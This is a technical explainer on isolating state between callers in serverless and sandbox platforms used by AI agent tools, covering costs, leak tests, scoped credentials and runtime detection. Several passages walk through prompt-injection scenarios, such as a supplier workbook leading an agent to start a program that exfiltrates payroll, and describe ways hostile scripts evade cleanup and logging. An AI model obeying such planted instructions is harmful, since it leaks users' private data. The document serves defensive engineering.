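Suspending a MicroVM preserves everything in it, including anything an attacker has put there. Suppose Alice's agent opens a supplier's workbook, and a prompt injection leads the agent to run a script that starts a background program. The program waits for new spreadsheets and copies them to an outside server. Alice goes into a meeting, and after 15 minutes Lambda suspends the MicroVM with the program still in memory.

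Alice returns at 1 p.m. and uploads the payroll. Her request resumes the MicroVM, which restores both her work and the attacker's background program. The program continues from where it stopped and sends the payroll outside the company. On an ordinary Lambda function, the idle environment would probably have disappeared within minutes, along with the program.

A new MicroVM would start without the program, but also without Alice's price sheets. If the company's software copied her working folder into it, any note planted in that folder would be copied too. An altered library in the image would be worse, since every MicroVM launched from that image would have it.

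Restricting the network would stop the program from reaching the outside server. MicroVMs let developers configure outbound access to either the public internet or a private network. As with the hosted code tools, a planted note could still mislead the model even with the network restricted.

### The price of one session

AWS's price list includes an example of a coding session spread over an eight-hour working day. The developer uses the MicroVM for two and a half hours and suspends it six times for the rest of the day. For three quarters of its active time, the MicroVM uses 2 GB of memory and one virtual processor. For the other quarter, it uses 8 GB and four virtual processors.

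| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 6,750 s × (1 × $0.0000276944 + 2 × $0.0000036667) | $0.236 |
| Peak use | 2,250 s × four times that rate | $0.315 |
| Launch from the image | 2 GB × $0.00155 | $0.003 |
| Six suspensions and resumptions | 6 × 2 GB × ($0.0038 + $0.00155) | $0.064 |
| Snapshot storage | This session's share | $0.002 |
| **Total** | | **$0.62** |

If the MicroVM ran at its normal size during the five and a half idle hours instead of being suspended, the session would cost about $1.25, so suspension halves the bill. It doesn't save money during short breaks, because suspending and resuming this MicroVM costs about one cent, as much as running it for five minutes.

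These prices favour keeping a session over starting a new one. If a company launched a new MicroVM for every tool call, the launch would make up 98% of the price of a two-second call.

### Cloud Run sandboxes

Google announced a preview of Cloud Run sandboxes, which run inside an existing Cloud Run instance next to the application that starts them, on 9 July 2026. In *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes*, Pei and Block (2026) describe a test in which a service started, used and stopped 1,000 sandboxes with an average delay of half a second. Google doesn't charge extra for the sandboxes because they use the processors and memory that the customer already pays for.

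Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* explains the simplest command, `sandbox do`. It creates a sandbox, runs one program in it and deletes the sandbox afterwards. Several restrictions apply by default:

- The program cannot see the application's environment variables or reach the metadata server, which on Google Cloud supplies credentials.
- Google blocks all outbound network traffic.
- The program can read the file system of the host container, the one that runs the application, but cannot change it. If the developer allows writing, the changes go into a temporary layer in memory, called an overlay.
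- Google discards the overlay when the sandbox ends.

This solves several problems that `run_script` had on Lambda. A script could no longer take the execution role's credentials from its environment variables. It also could not leave a background program running after its sandbox ended, or alter a library that a later script would load. Alice's second script would start without the first one's changes, even if it ran only a minute later.

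### Old files in the host container

The read-only view gives a sandbox access to the host container's Python installation, libraries and temporary files. In one of Google's examples, the host writes a script to `/tmp/my-scripts/task.py`, and a new sandbox then runs it from there. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Run sandbox CLI reference*, a sandbox uses the host's whole file system (`/`) unless the developer specifies another root directory.

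A later sandbox can therefore read files that the host saved for an earlier caller. Suppose that the company moves `run_script` to Cloud Run:

```python
def run_script(req):
    path = f"/tmp/{req.file_id}.csv"
    download(req.file_id, path)               # runs in the host container
    result = subprocess.run(
        ["sandbox", "do", "--", "/usr/bin/python3", "-c", req.script],
        capture_output=True, text=True)
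    return result.stdout
```

Every script gets a new sandbox and every spreadsheet has a unique name, but Alice's payroll spreadsheet stays in the host's `/tmp` after her sandbox is gone. Bob's script can list that directory and print every file in it, even with the network blocked.

Google's example uses a harmless script, but the sandbox would treat a file of customer data the same way. File permissions may not be enough protection, since programs in a sandbox can use `sudo` to gain administrator rights. Clean-up is also harder because a Cloud Run instance can handle 80 requests at once by default, so Bob's script may run while Alice's file is still in use. To prevent this leak, the developer has to keep customers' files out of the directories that sandboxes can access.

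### Files that the developer chooses to keep

Exporting files can bring back a leak that discarding the overlay prevents. A developer can tell a sandbox to save its changed files as an archive in the host container, and a later sandbox can import them. The `--sync-tar` option imports the archive if it exists and saves a new version at the end. Google's example uses the path `/tmp/work.tar`.

If the developer of the file-analysis tool copied that path into the code for all customers, Bob's sandbox would start with Alice's files. This is the same problem as the fixed file name in the early Lambda examples, except that the archive can hold an entire working folder. If Alice's script had altered a library in the overlay, Bob would get the altered version too. Giving each session its own archive would stop the import, but other sandboxes could still open the archives as long as they were in the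 host's `/tmp`.

Developers can also give a sandbox write access to a directory in the host container, or keep a named sandbox running in the background and send it further commands. A named sandbox that serves both Alice and Bob can leak state between them, as a warm Lambda environment can.

Sandboxes also share the host container's processors and memory, according to Google Cloud's *Configure sandboxes for services*. The overlay is held in memory too, so a script that writes very large files could slow or stop the application for everyone on that instance.

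### AgentCore and Azure dynamic sessions

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running whole agents. According to AWS, the AgentCore runtime gives each session a dedicated microVM for up to eight hours and keeps the session's context between calls. Cui explains that AgentCore also sends each session to the right microVM and shuts down idle ones, tasks that Lambda MicroVMs leave to the developer.

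The application can supply the session identifier, so it must not give Bob Alice's identifier. This remained true after MCP removed sessions in July 2026. For MCP servers that use the new version, AgentCore uses its own header to keep related requests together, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

Shared storage can connect sessions that the microVMs keep apart. Since May 2026, developers have been able to attach network file systems to AgentCore sessions. In November, AWS added a way to attach a storage bucket directly. One line in the configuration sets the folder's path. If the developer includes the session identifier in that path, each session gets its own folder. With a fixed path, all sessions share one folder, and an attacker's note from Alice's session can reach Bob's agent.

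In August 2026, AWS added a second way to run AgentCore sessions, on virtual machines in the customer's own account. Tarre (2026) reports in *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* that several agents can share one such session for up to 14 days. This suits agents that work together on a long task, but a planted file that could mislead one of them can also remain for up to 14 days, compared with eight hours in a microVM.

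Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, runs in microVMs based on Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtualisation software, according to InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution*. The microVMs provide a strong boundary between sessions, but they would not separate two customers whom an application had put into the same session. InfoQ's comparison does not cover how long a session keeps its files.

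### How the five products compare

| Product | Which calls can share an environment | What it keeps between calls | When it discards state | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda tenant isolation mode | Calls with the same tenant identifier | Memory, temporary files and background programs | When Lambda ends the environment | Earlier calls' data within a tenant; other tenants' stored files, if the shared role can read them |
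| Lambda MicroVMs | Any calls that the application sends to the same MicroVM | Memory, disk and running programs, even while suspended | At termination, no more than 8 hours after launch | Malicious files and programs within a session; everything in it, if the application sends a call to the wrong MicroVM |
| Cloud Run sandboxes | By default none, since each run gets a new sandbox | Nothing, unless the developer exports files, shares a directory or reuses a sandbox | When the sandbox ends | Files that the host container saved for other callers |
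| AgentCore with microVMs | Calls with the same session identifier | The session's memory and files | When the session ends, after up to 8 hours | Malicious files within a session; data in storage that sessions share |
| Azure dynamic sessions | Calls that the application sends to the same session | Not covered by InfoQ | Not covered by InfoQ | Anything left in a session that two customers share |

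For the file-analysis tool, the choice depends mainly on whether Alice's next call needs her earlier files. If it does, a MicroVM or an AgentCore session fits better than a new environment for every call. If each call is independent, a Cloud Run sandbox gives the smallest unit of isolation, provided the host container holds no customer data.

A company that stays on AWS can also isolate every call. At AWS's prices, 100,000 two-second calls with 2 GB of memory cost roughly $7 on ordinary Lambda with warm starts, $40 in tenant isolation mode with a new identifier for each call, and $317 with a new MicroVM for each call. These figures exclude the time for set-up code, which would especially raise the cost of tenant isolation mode.

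Tenant isolation mode would also run into its limit of 2,500 environments. If idle environments last six minutes, that limit allows about seven new ones per second, or roughly 600,000 calls a day with perfectly even traffic. Real traffic has peaks, so the practical number would be lower.

### Changes up to December 2026

Lambda MicroVMs expanded from five AWS regions to ten in August 2026, according to AWS (2026). Google's configuration guide for sandboxes in individual Cloud Run instances still carried a beta label that month.

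AWS also added new products that isolate at other levels. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes a November release for customers who run containers on AWS. The release puts each pod, a group of containers that run together, into its own Firecracker microVM at no extra charge. This would make it harder for a code-running tool in a pod to attack other programs on the same machine, but it does not separate Alice from Bob if one pod serves both.

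Lambda Web Functions, which AWS released in October, let one environment handle several requests at once, as Lambda Managed Instances do. AWS offers tenant isolation mode for Event Functions. A developer who moved the file-analysis tool to a Web Function to save money could therefore lose the separation between tenants and add the risks of overlapping calls.

Another November change lets customers combine a lasting session with disposable runs. AgentCore sessions on the customer's own virtual machines can now start smaller virtual machines inside themselves. Alice's agent could keep its price sheets in the session and open a supplier's workbook in an inner machine that receives only a copy of that file. If the workbook's hidden text led the agent to start a program there, deleting the inner machine would remove the program. The text could still reach the model through the script's output,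 and the model could then write it into the session's files.

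## What tool developers can do and test (as of December 2026)

Developers can decide how much isolation a tool needs by asking who shares the environment, who wrote the code that runs there, and whether any state must last from one call to the next. A separate machine for each workbook makes sense when the workbook's contents may be hostile, but a tool that converts euros to dollars doesn't need one.

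### Choosing a unit of isolation

If every caller is allowed to see all the data a tool handles, a warm start can produce wrong answers but can't expose a secret. Otherwise, callers should share an environment only if they are allowed to see each other's data.

Developers can have their own code clear the state it leaves behind, but code from a model, a customer or a stranger needs a boundary that it can't alter. Libraries that open strangers' files call for almost as much caution, because a flaw in one can let a file run code, as Avrahami demonstrated on Lambda.

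A tool can sometimes keep state between calls without keeping the environment. If the next call needs only a table of cleaned prices, the tool can save the table outside the environment. But if the next call needs a program that is still running, the environment has to survive and should belong to only one session.

| Tool | Callers to keep apart | Whose code runs | What must last | Suitable unit |
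|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency converter | None, if requests contain only amounts and currencies | The developer's | Exchange rates, which are the same for everybody | One ordinary function for all callers |
| Document parser | Users who may not see each other's files | The developer's, plus a library that reads strangers' files | Nothing | An environment per tenant or user, or a new sandbox per document |
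| Code interpreter | Every session | The model's | Files, and sometimes variables and programs | A microVM or hosted container per session, or a new sandbox per script if nothing must last |

Many agent frameworks provide less than this. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found no isolation in 17% of the projects it examined, a separate child process in 45% and a container in 31%. A child process has its own memory, but it normally shares the disk with the program that started it.

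### Correcting the leaking function

The first version of the file-analysis tool changed a global setting, used a fixed file name and ignored failed downloads. This version corrects all three faults. It also runs an outside program, here called `csv-repair`, to show how to deal with child processes:

```python
DEFAULTS = {"currency": "USD"}                 # no call changes this

def handler(event, context):
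    for old in glob.glob("/tmp/job-*"):        # left by a call that crashed
        shutil.rmtree(old)
    settings = {**DEFAULTS, **event.get("options", {})}
    with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory(prefix="job-", dir="/tmp") as folder:
        path = os.path.join(folder, "input.csv")
        if download(event["file_id"], path) != 0:
            raise RuntimeError("download failed")
        run(["csv-repair", path], folder, seconds=20)
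        return analyse(path, settings)

def run(command, folder, seconds):
    child = subprocess.Popen(command, cwd=folder, start_new_session=True)
    try:
        if child.wait(timeout=seconds) != 0:
            raise RuntimeError("repair failed")
    finally:
        try:
            os.killpg(child.pid, signal.SIGKILL)   # the program and its children
        except ProcessLookupError:
            pass                                   # nothing left to end
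        child.wait()
```

Alice's choice of euros now exists only in a local variable. Her spreadsheet goes into a new folder with a random name, which Python deletes when the `with` block ends, even after an error. If the developer again forgot to check the download, Bob's call would fail because the file wouldn't exist, instead of totalling Alice's salaries.

Random names also prevent an attacker from predicting a temporary file's name and putting a file there before the program does. OpenDev, a platform for open-source projects, describes this attack in its secure-coding advice. In a reused environment, the attacker could plant the file during an earlier call.

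The `run` function ends the outside program and any children in its process group before Python deletes the folder. If Python deleted the folder first, a program still running could write Alice's data to the disk after the clean-up.

The loop at the start covers calls that ended too abruptly to clean up. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warns that a `finally` block may not run if a process ends abnormally. Lambda's reset after a crash also leaves `/tmp` untouched. The loop therefore removes Alice's folder before Bob's work begins. If it can't, Bob's call fails. The loop is suitable only where an environment handles one call at a time, because it would delete folders that overlapping calls were still using.

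### Why clean-up does not stop hostile code

Suppose the company uses the same clean-up for `run_script`, which runs code written by a model. A malicious script can start a background program and move it into a new process group with one standard system call. `killpg` then misses the program, which can resume during Bob's call, find his randomly named folder and copy his invoices.

The developer could also search for stray programs, but the script runs with the same user rights as the handler doing the search and may be able to interfere with it. Clean-up code is useful against honest mistakes, but the platform has to discard the environment or restore it from outside to protect against hostile code.

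### Credentials for one caller and one call

Even in a new environment, a script can read another tenant's files if it has credentials for them. AWS's *Preventing cross tenant access* describes two ways to prevent this. A company can deploy a separate function with its own execution role for each tenant, or it can share one function among tenants and obtain narrower credentials for each request.

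Hany and Schmitz, in *Applying Dynamically Generated Isolation Policies in SaaS Environments*, built the second arrangement with a "token vending machine", a small library that issues temporary credentials. It works roughly as follows:

1. Alice's request arrives with a signed token that names her tenant.
2. The library checks the token and inserts the tenant's name into a template for an access policy.
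3. It asks AWS's Security Token Service for temporary credentials under a broad role, and attaches the policy to the request.
4. The function uses those credentials to fetch the data.

The attached policy can only take permissions away. According to AWS, the credentials allow whatever both the role and the policy allow:

effective permissions = role's permissions ∩ attached policy.

If the role can read every upload and the policy names only Alice's spreadsheet, the credentials open that one file. This policy would limit them to a single call's needs:

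```json
{"Version": "2012-10-17",
 "Statement": [{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
   "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::uploads/alice-co/f_3021.csv"}]}
```

The credentials will outlast the call, because the shortest lifetime AWS allows is 15 minutes. An environment that serves a call every five seconds could handle 180 calls in that time. The function should therefore keep the credentials in local variables and never reuse them for another caller.

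Some standard advice, however, encourages developers to keep state between calls. Hany and Schmitz suggest caching each tenant's credentials until they expire, to save time. An AWS code-checking rule flags code that creates a new AWS client (the object that sends requests to an AWS service) in every call. Sharing one client is fine for data that all callers may read, but not if the client holds one user's credentials.

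Where the credentials are narrowed also matters. In sample code published by InfoQ, the function itself requests the narrow credentials, so its execution role must have permission to assume the broad role. A malicious script that obtains the execution role's credentials could assume the broad role without attaching a policy and gain access to everyone's data. Hany and Schmitz provide a "watchdog" that raises an alert when it detects a request without a policy, but the alert comes after the credentials have been issued.

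In a safer arrangement described on AWS re:Post, a separate function called an authorizer checks the caller's token and requests the credentials before the tool runs. The tool then doesn't need permission to assume the broad role. But it receives the credentials inside the event, so an intruder who controls the runtime would collect every later caller's credentials. The arrangement works best when tenants also have separate environments.

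The sandbox can also run without credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends a design in which the agent names a service and a trusted component outside the agent adds the credential to the request, but only for the address configured for that service. In *Guarding Serverless Applications with SecLambda*, Jegan, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried a similar separation for ordinary functions. Their guard kept credentials out of the function's code, but it required a modified container runtime, which Lambda's customers can't install.

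None of this guarantees that an agent uses its access as the user intended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a token tied to a secret key doesn't prove that the model chose a tool for an authorised purpose. If a planted note misleads Alice's agent, the agent can still misuse any access she gave it.

### Passing state from one call to the next

Suppose that Alice's agent cleans a price list in one call and plots it in the next. The first tool can save the cleaned list in shared storage and return a handle, which the agent passes to the second. Any environment can then serve either call:

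```python
def save_dataset(data, caller):
    handle = secrets.token_urlsafe(16)                   # 128 random bits
    store.put(handle, {"data": data,
                       "owner": (caller.tenant_id, caller.user_id),
                       "source": "supplier workbook",
                       "expires": time.time() + 86400})  # 24 hours
    return handle

def load_dataset(handle, caller):
    item = store.get(handle)
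    if item is None or item["owner"] != (caller.tenant_id, caller.user_id):
        raise LookupError("no such dataset")
    if item["expires"] < time.time():
        raise LookupError("dataset expired; run clean_prices again")
    return item["data"], item["source"]
```

The `caller` object has to come from the verified access token. If Bob presents Alice's handle, he gets the same answer as for a handle that doesn't exist.

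For tools used by language models, Alexander also recommends that the tool's description state how long its handles last, because the model can't see a policy that appears only in the server's documentation. Alexander recommends that errors make clear when a handle has expired, so the model can recreate the data instead of repeating the failed call. An agent will also lose track of its data, Alexander warns, if the application drops the handles when it shortens a long conversation.

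The `source` field records where the data came from, which an exported text file doesn't show. The application can use it to warn the model that the content is untrusted, although a label won't stop every prompt injection.

### A marker test

To test for leaks, a developer can plant a unique marker in one caller's data and look for it in later calls. This function runs in test deployments at the start of each call, after the clean-up loop:

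```python
MARKER = re.compile(rb"LEAK-[0-9a-f]{32}")
process_id = None

def look_for_markers(own_marker):
    global process_id
    process_id = process_id or uuid.uuid4().hex
    found = set(MARKER.findall(repr(globals()).encode()))
    for path in pathlib.Path("/tmp").rglob("*"):
        if path.is_file():
            found |= set(MARKER.findall(path.read_bytes()))
    return process_id, found - {own_marker}
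```

The test then has five steps:

1. **Plant.** Send a call as Alice with a marker in her spreadsheet, such as `LEAK-` followed by 32 random characters from 0–9 and a–f. Include a salary of 7,391,846.13, because the tool returns a total and a text marker would not appear in it.
2. **Search.** Send a call as Bob with a different marker. Check his answer for Alice's marker or the unusual amount, and check what the function found in global variables and files.
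3. **Confirm reuse.** Count the result only if both calls report the same process identifier. If Bob's call ran in a new environment, the absence of Alice's marker proves nothing.
4. **Break things.** Repeat the test with a failed download in Bob's call, then with an error, a crash and a timeout in Alice's.
5. **Overlap.** Run many calls for both users at once, and check that each answer contains only its own caller's data.

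After a crash or timeout, the environment gets a new process but keeps its disk, so step 4 needs a second identifier, stored in a file, like the one Wang and colleagues used to tell environments apart. The logs may not be enough because, according to AWS, Lambda doesn't list the repeated initialisation after a failure as a separate phase in its main logs.

Searching global variables finds ordinary mistakes such as the `rows` list, but can miss data inside more complex objects. A stricter test reads all of the process's memory. It may find remnants of Alice's call that no normal code would read, but that are still a concern if the environment runs untrusted scripts.

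Step 5 tests different things on different platforms. On an ordinary Lambda function, overlapping calls run in separate environments, so the step mainly tests shared caches and any server in front of the function. For an MCP server, both test clients should use the same request numbers, because the leak in the TypeScript kit required matching numbers. On Lambda Managed Instances, Python calls share `/tmp` but run in separate processes. If an environment has 16 processes and calls go to them at random, a tester needs 47 later calls for a 95% chance of reaching Alice's process.

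To test for integrity leaks, the developer compares two answers instead of looking for a marker. The developer sends Bob's request to a new environment and records the answer, then sends the same request to an environment where Alice has already asked for euros. If the answers differ, something from her call survived.

If the tool relies on a platform's tenant separation, the developer can test that separation directly by logging environment and tenant identifiers together. No environment should appear with two tenants, even if no marker leaks.

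Promptfoo's *Cross-Session Leak Plugin* automates a simpler version of this test for AI applications. It sends a secret, such as "BLUE RABBIT 42", as one user and asks for it as another. The plugin checks only the application's answer, so a pass could mean that the secret is gone, or that it is still on the disk and the model didn't read it.

### What a negative result does not prove

If *n* independent tests with confirmed reuse find no leak, the true leak rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, 300 clean tests rule out only rates above roughly 1%. A tool that handles 100,000 calls a day could pass those tests and still leak state in hundreds of calls daily.

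Rare faults are the main problem. If the original function leaks only when one download in a thousand fails, 300 ordinary test calls have a 74% chance of missing the leak, since 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 3,000 calls. A developer who makes a download fail on purpose finds the leak in a single call, if that call reuses Alice's environment.

The search can also miss a marker inside a modern spreadsheet file, because the file is compressed and the marker doesn't appear as plain text. The test doesn't cover data that another service stores or hostile code designed to evade the search. A new library can introduce a leak, so developers should rerun the test after each update.

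### What code checkers catch

Static rules examine code without running it. Sonar's rule on forgotten temporary files, RSPEC-7620, would apply to the first version of the file-analysis tool, but it makes an exception for files the developer keeps as a cache. The function that reused `/tmp/input.csv` whenever the file existed appeared to use it as such a cache. Its safety depended on whose data the file contained, which the code alone may not reveal. The rule also doesn't cover global variables such as the `rows` list.

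Datadog's rule *Do not hardcode temporary file or directory names* flags fixed names at "Info" severity. It is meant to prevent an attacker from creating a link under the expected name and causing the program to overwrite another file. A function that uses random names could satisfy the rule and still leave every customer's spreadsheet on the disk.

Neither rule description gives a detection rate. Older sample code would be a poor test of a rule about `/tmp`. Jegan and colleagues inspected 50 open-source serverless applications in 2019, 40 of them from AWS, and found none that stored data on the local disk. Tools that convert files or run scripts for agents use the disk far more.

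### What runtime detection catches

Developers can monitor functions at runtime for unusual behavior. In *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment*, Lavi, Brodt and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on logs from two AWS applications, an airline booking system and a video service. The networks learned the usual order, timing and targets of each function's operations, and flagged sequences they could not reproduce accurately.

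The researchers evaluated 12 functions and simulated attacks on seven of them. The attacks copied data to a public storage bucket, performed unusual database operations or ran up costs. The system detected every attack, 96.7% of its alerts were correct, and it wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal sequences. Most false alarms came from cold starts, which were rare in the training data.

Those figures depend on how common attacks are. In the test, about 10% of the attacked functions' runs were malicious. Suppose a tool handles 100,000 calls a day, ten of them malicious, and the same error rates apply to each call. The system would catch all ten but also raise about 300 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alerts would be real.

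The method is also poorly suited to accidental leaks, because when Bob's call totals Alice's leftover spreadsheet, it may perform the same operations in the same order as a correct call. It could also miss some attacks. Lavi and colleagues collected their data with AWS X-Ray and assumed that an attacker can't control the logging. But Jegan and colleagues had reported in 2020 that X-Ray recorded only requests made through certain libraries, and that a Python program could avoid it by opening a network connection directly.

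*Silent Failures in Stateless Systems* (Nguyen, Elmroth and Bhuyan, 2025) also warns that cloud logs often arrive late and lack detail, and that an attacker can spread malicious steps over several calls so that none looks suspicious alone. A script that plants a file in one call and reads Bob's data in another would fit that pattern.

Stolen credentials are easier to notice. Sophos' *Detecting the Use of Stolen AWS Lambda Credentials* records the network address from which each new environment first contacts AWS's logging service, then searches for later requests that use the same credentials from an unfamiliar address. This could reveal an attempt like the one at Langfuse, where someone tried a function's credentials from outside. The credentials last 12 hours by default, so they may still work after the environment is gone.

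The method doesn't detect a script that uses the credentials from inside the environment, because its requests come from the expected address. It also relies on undocumented behaviour that AWS could change.
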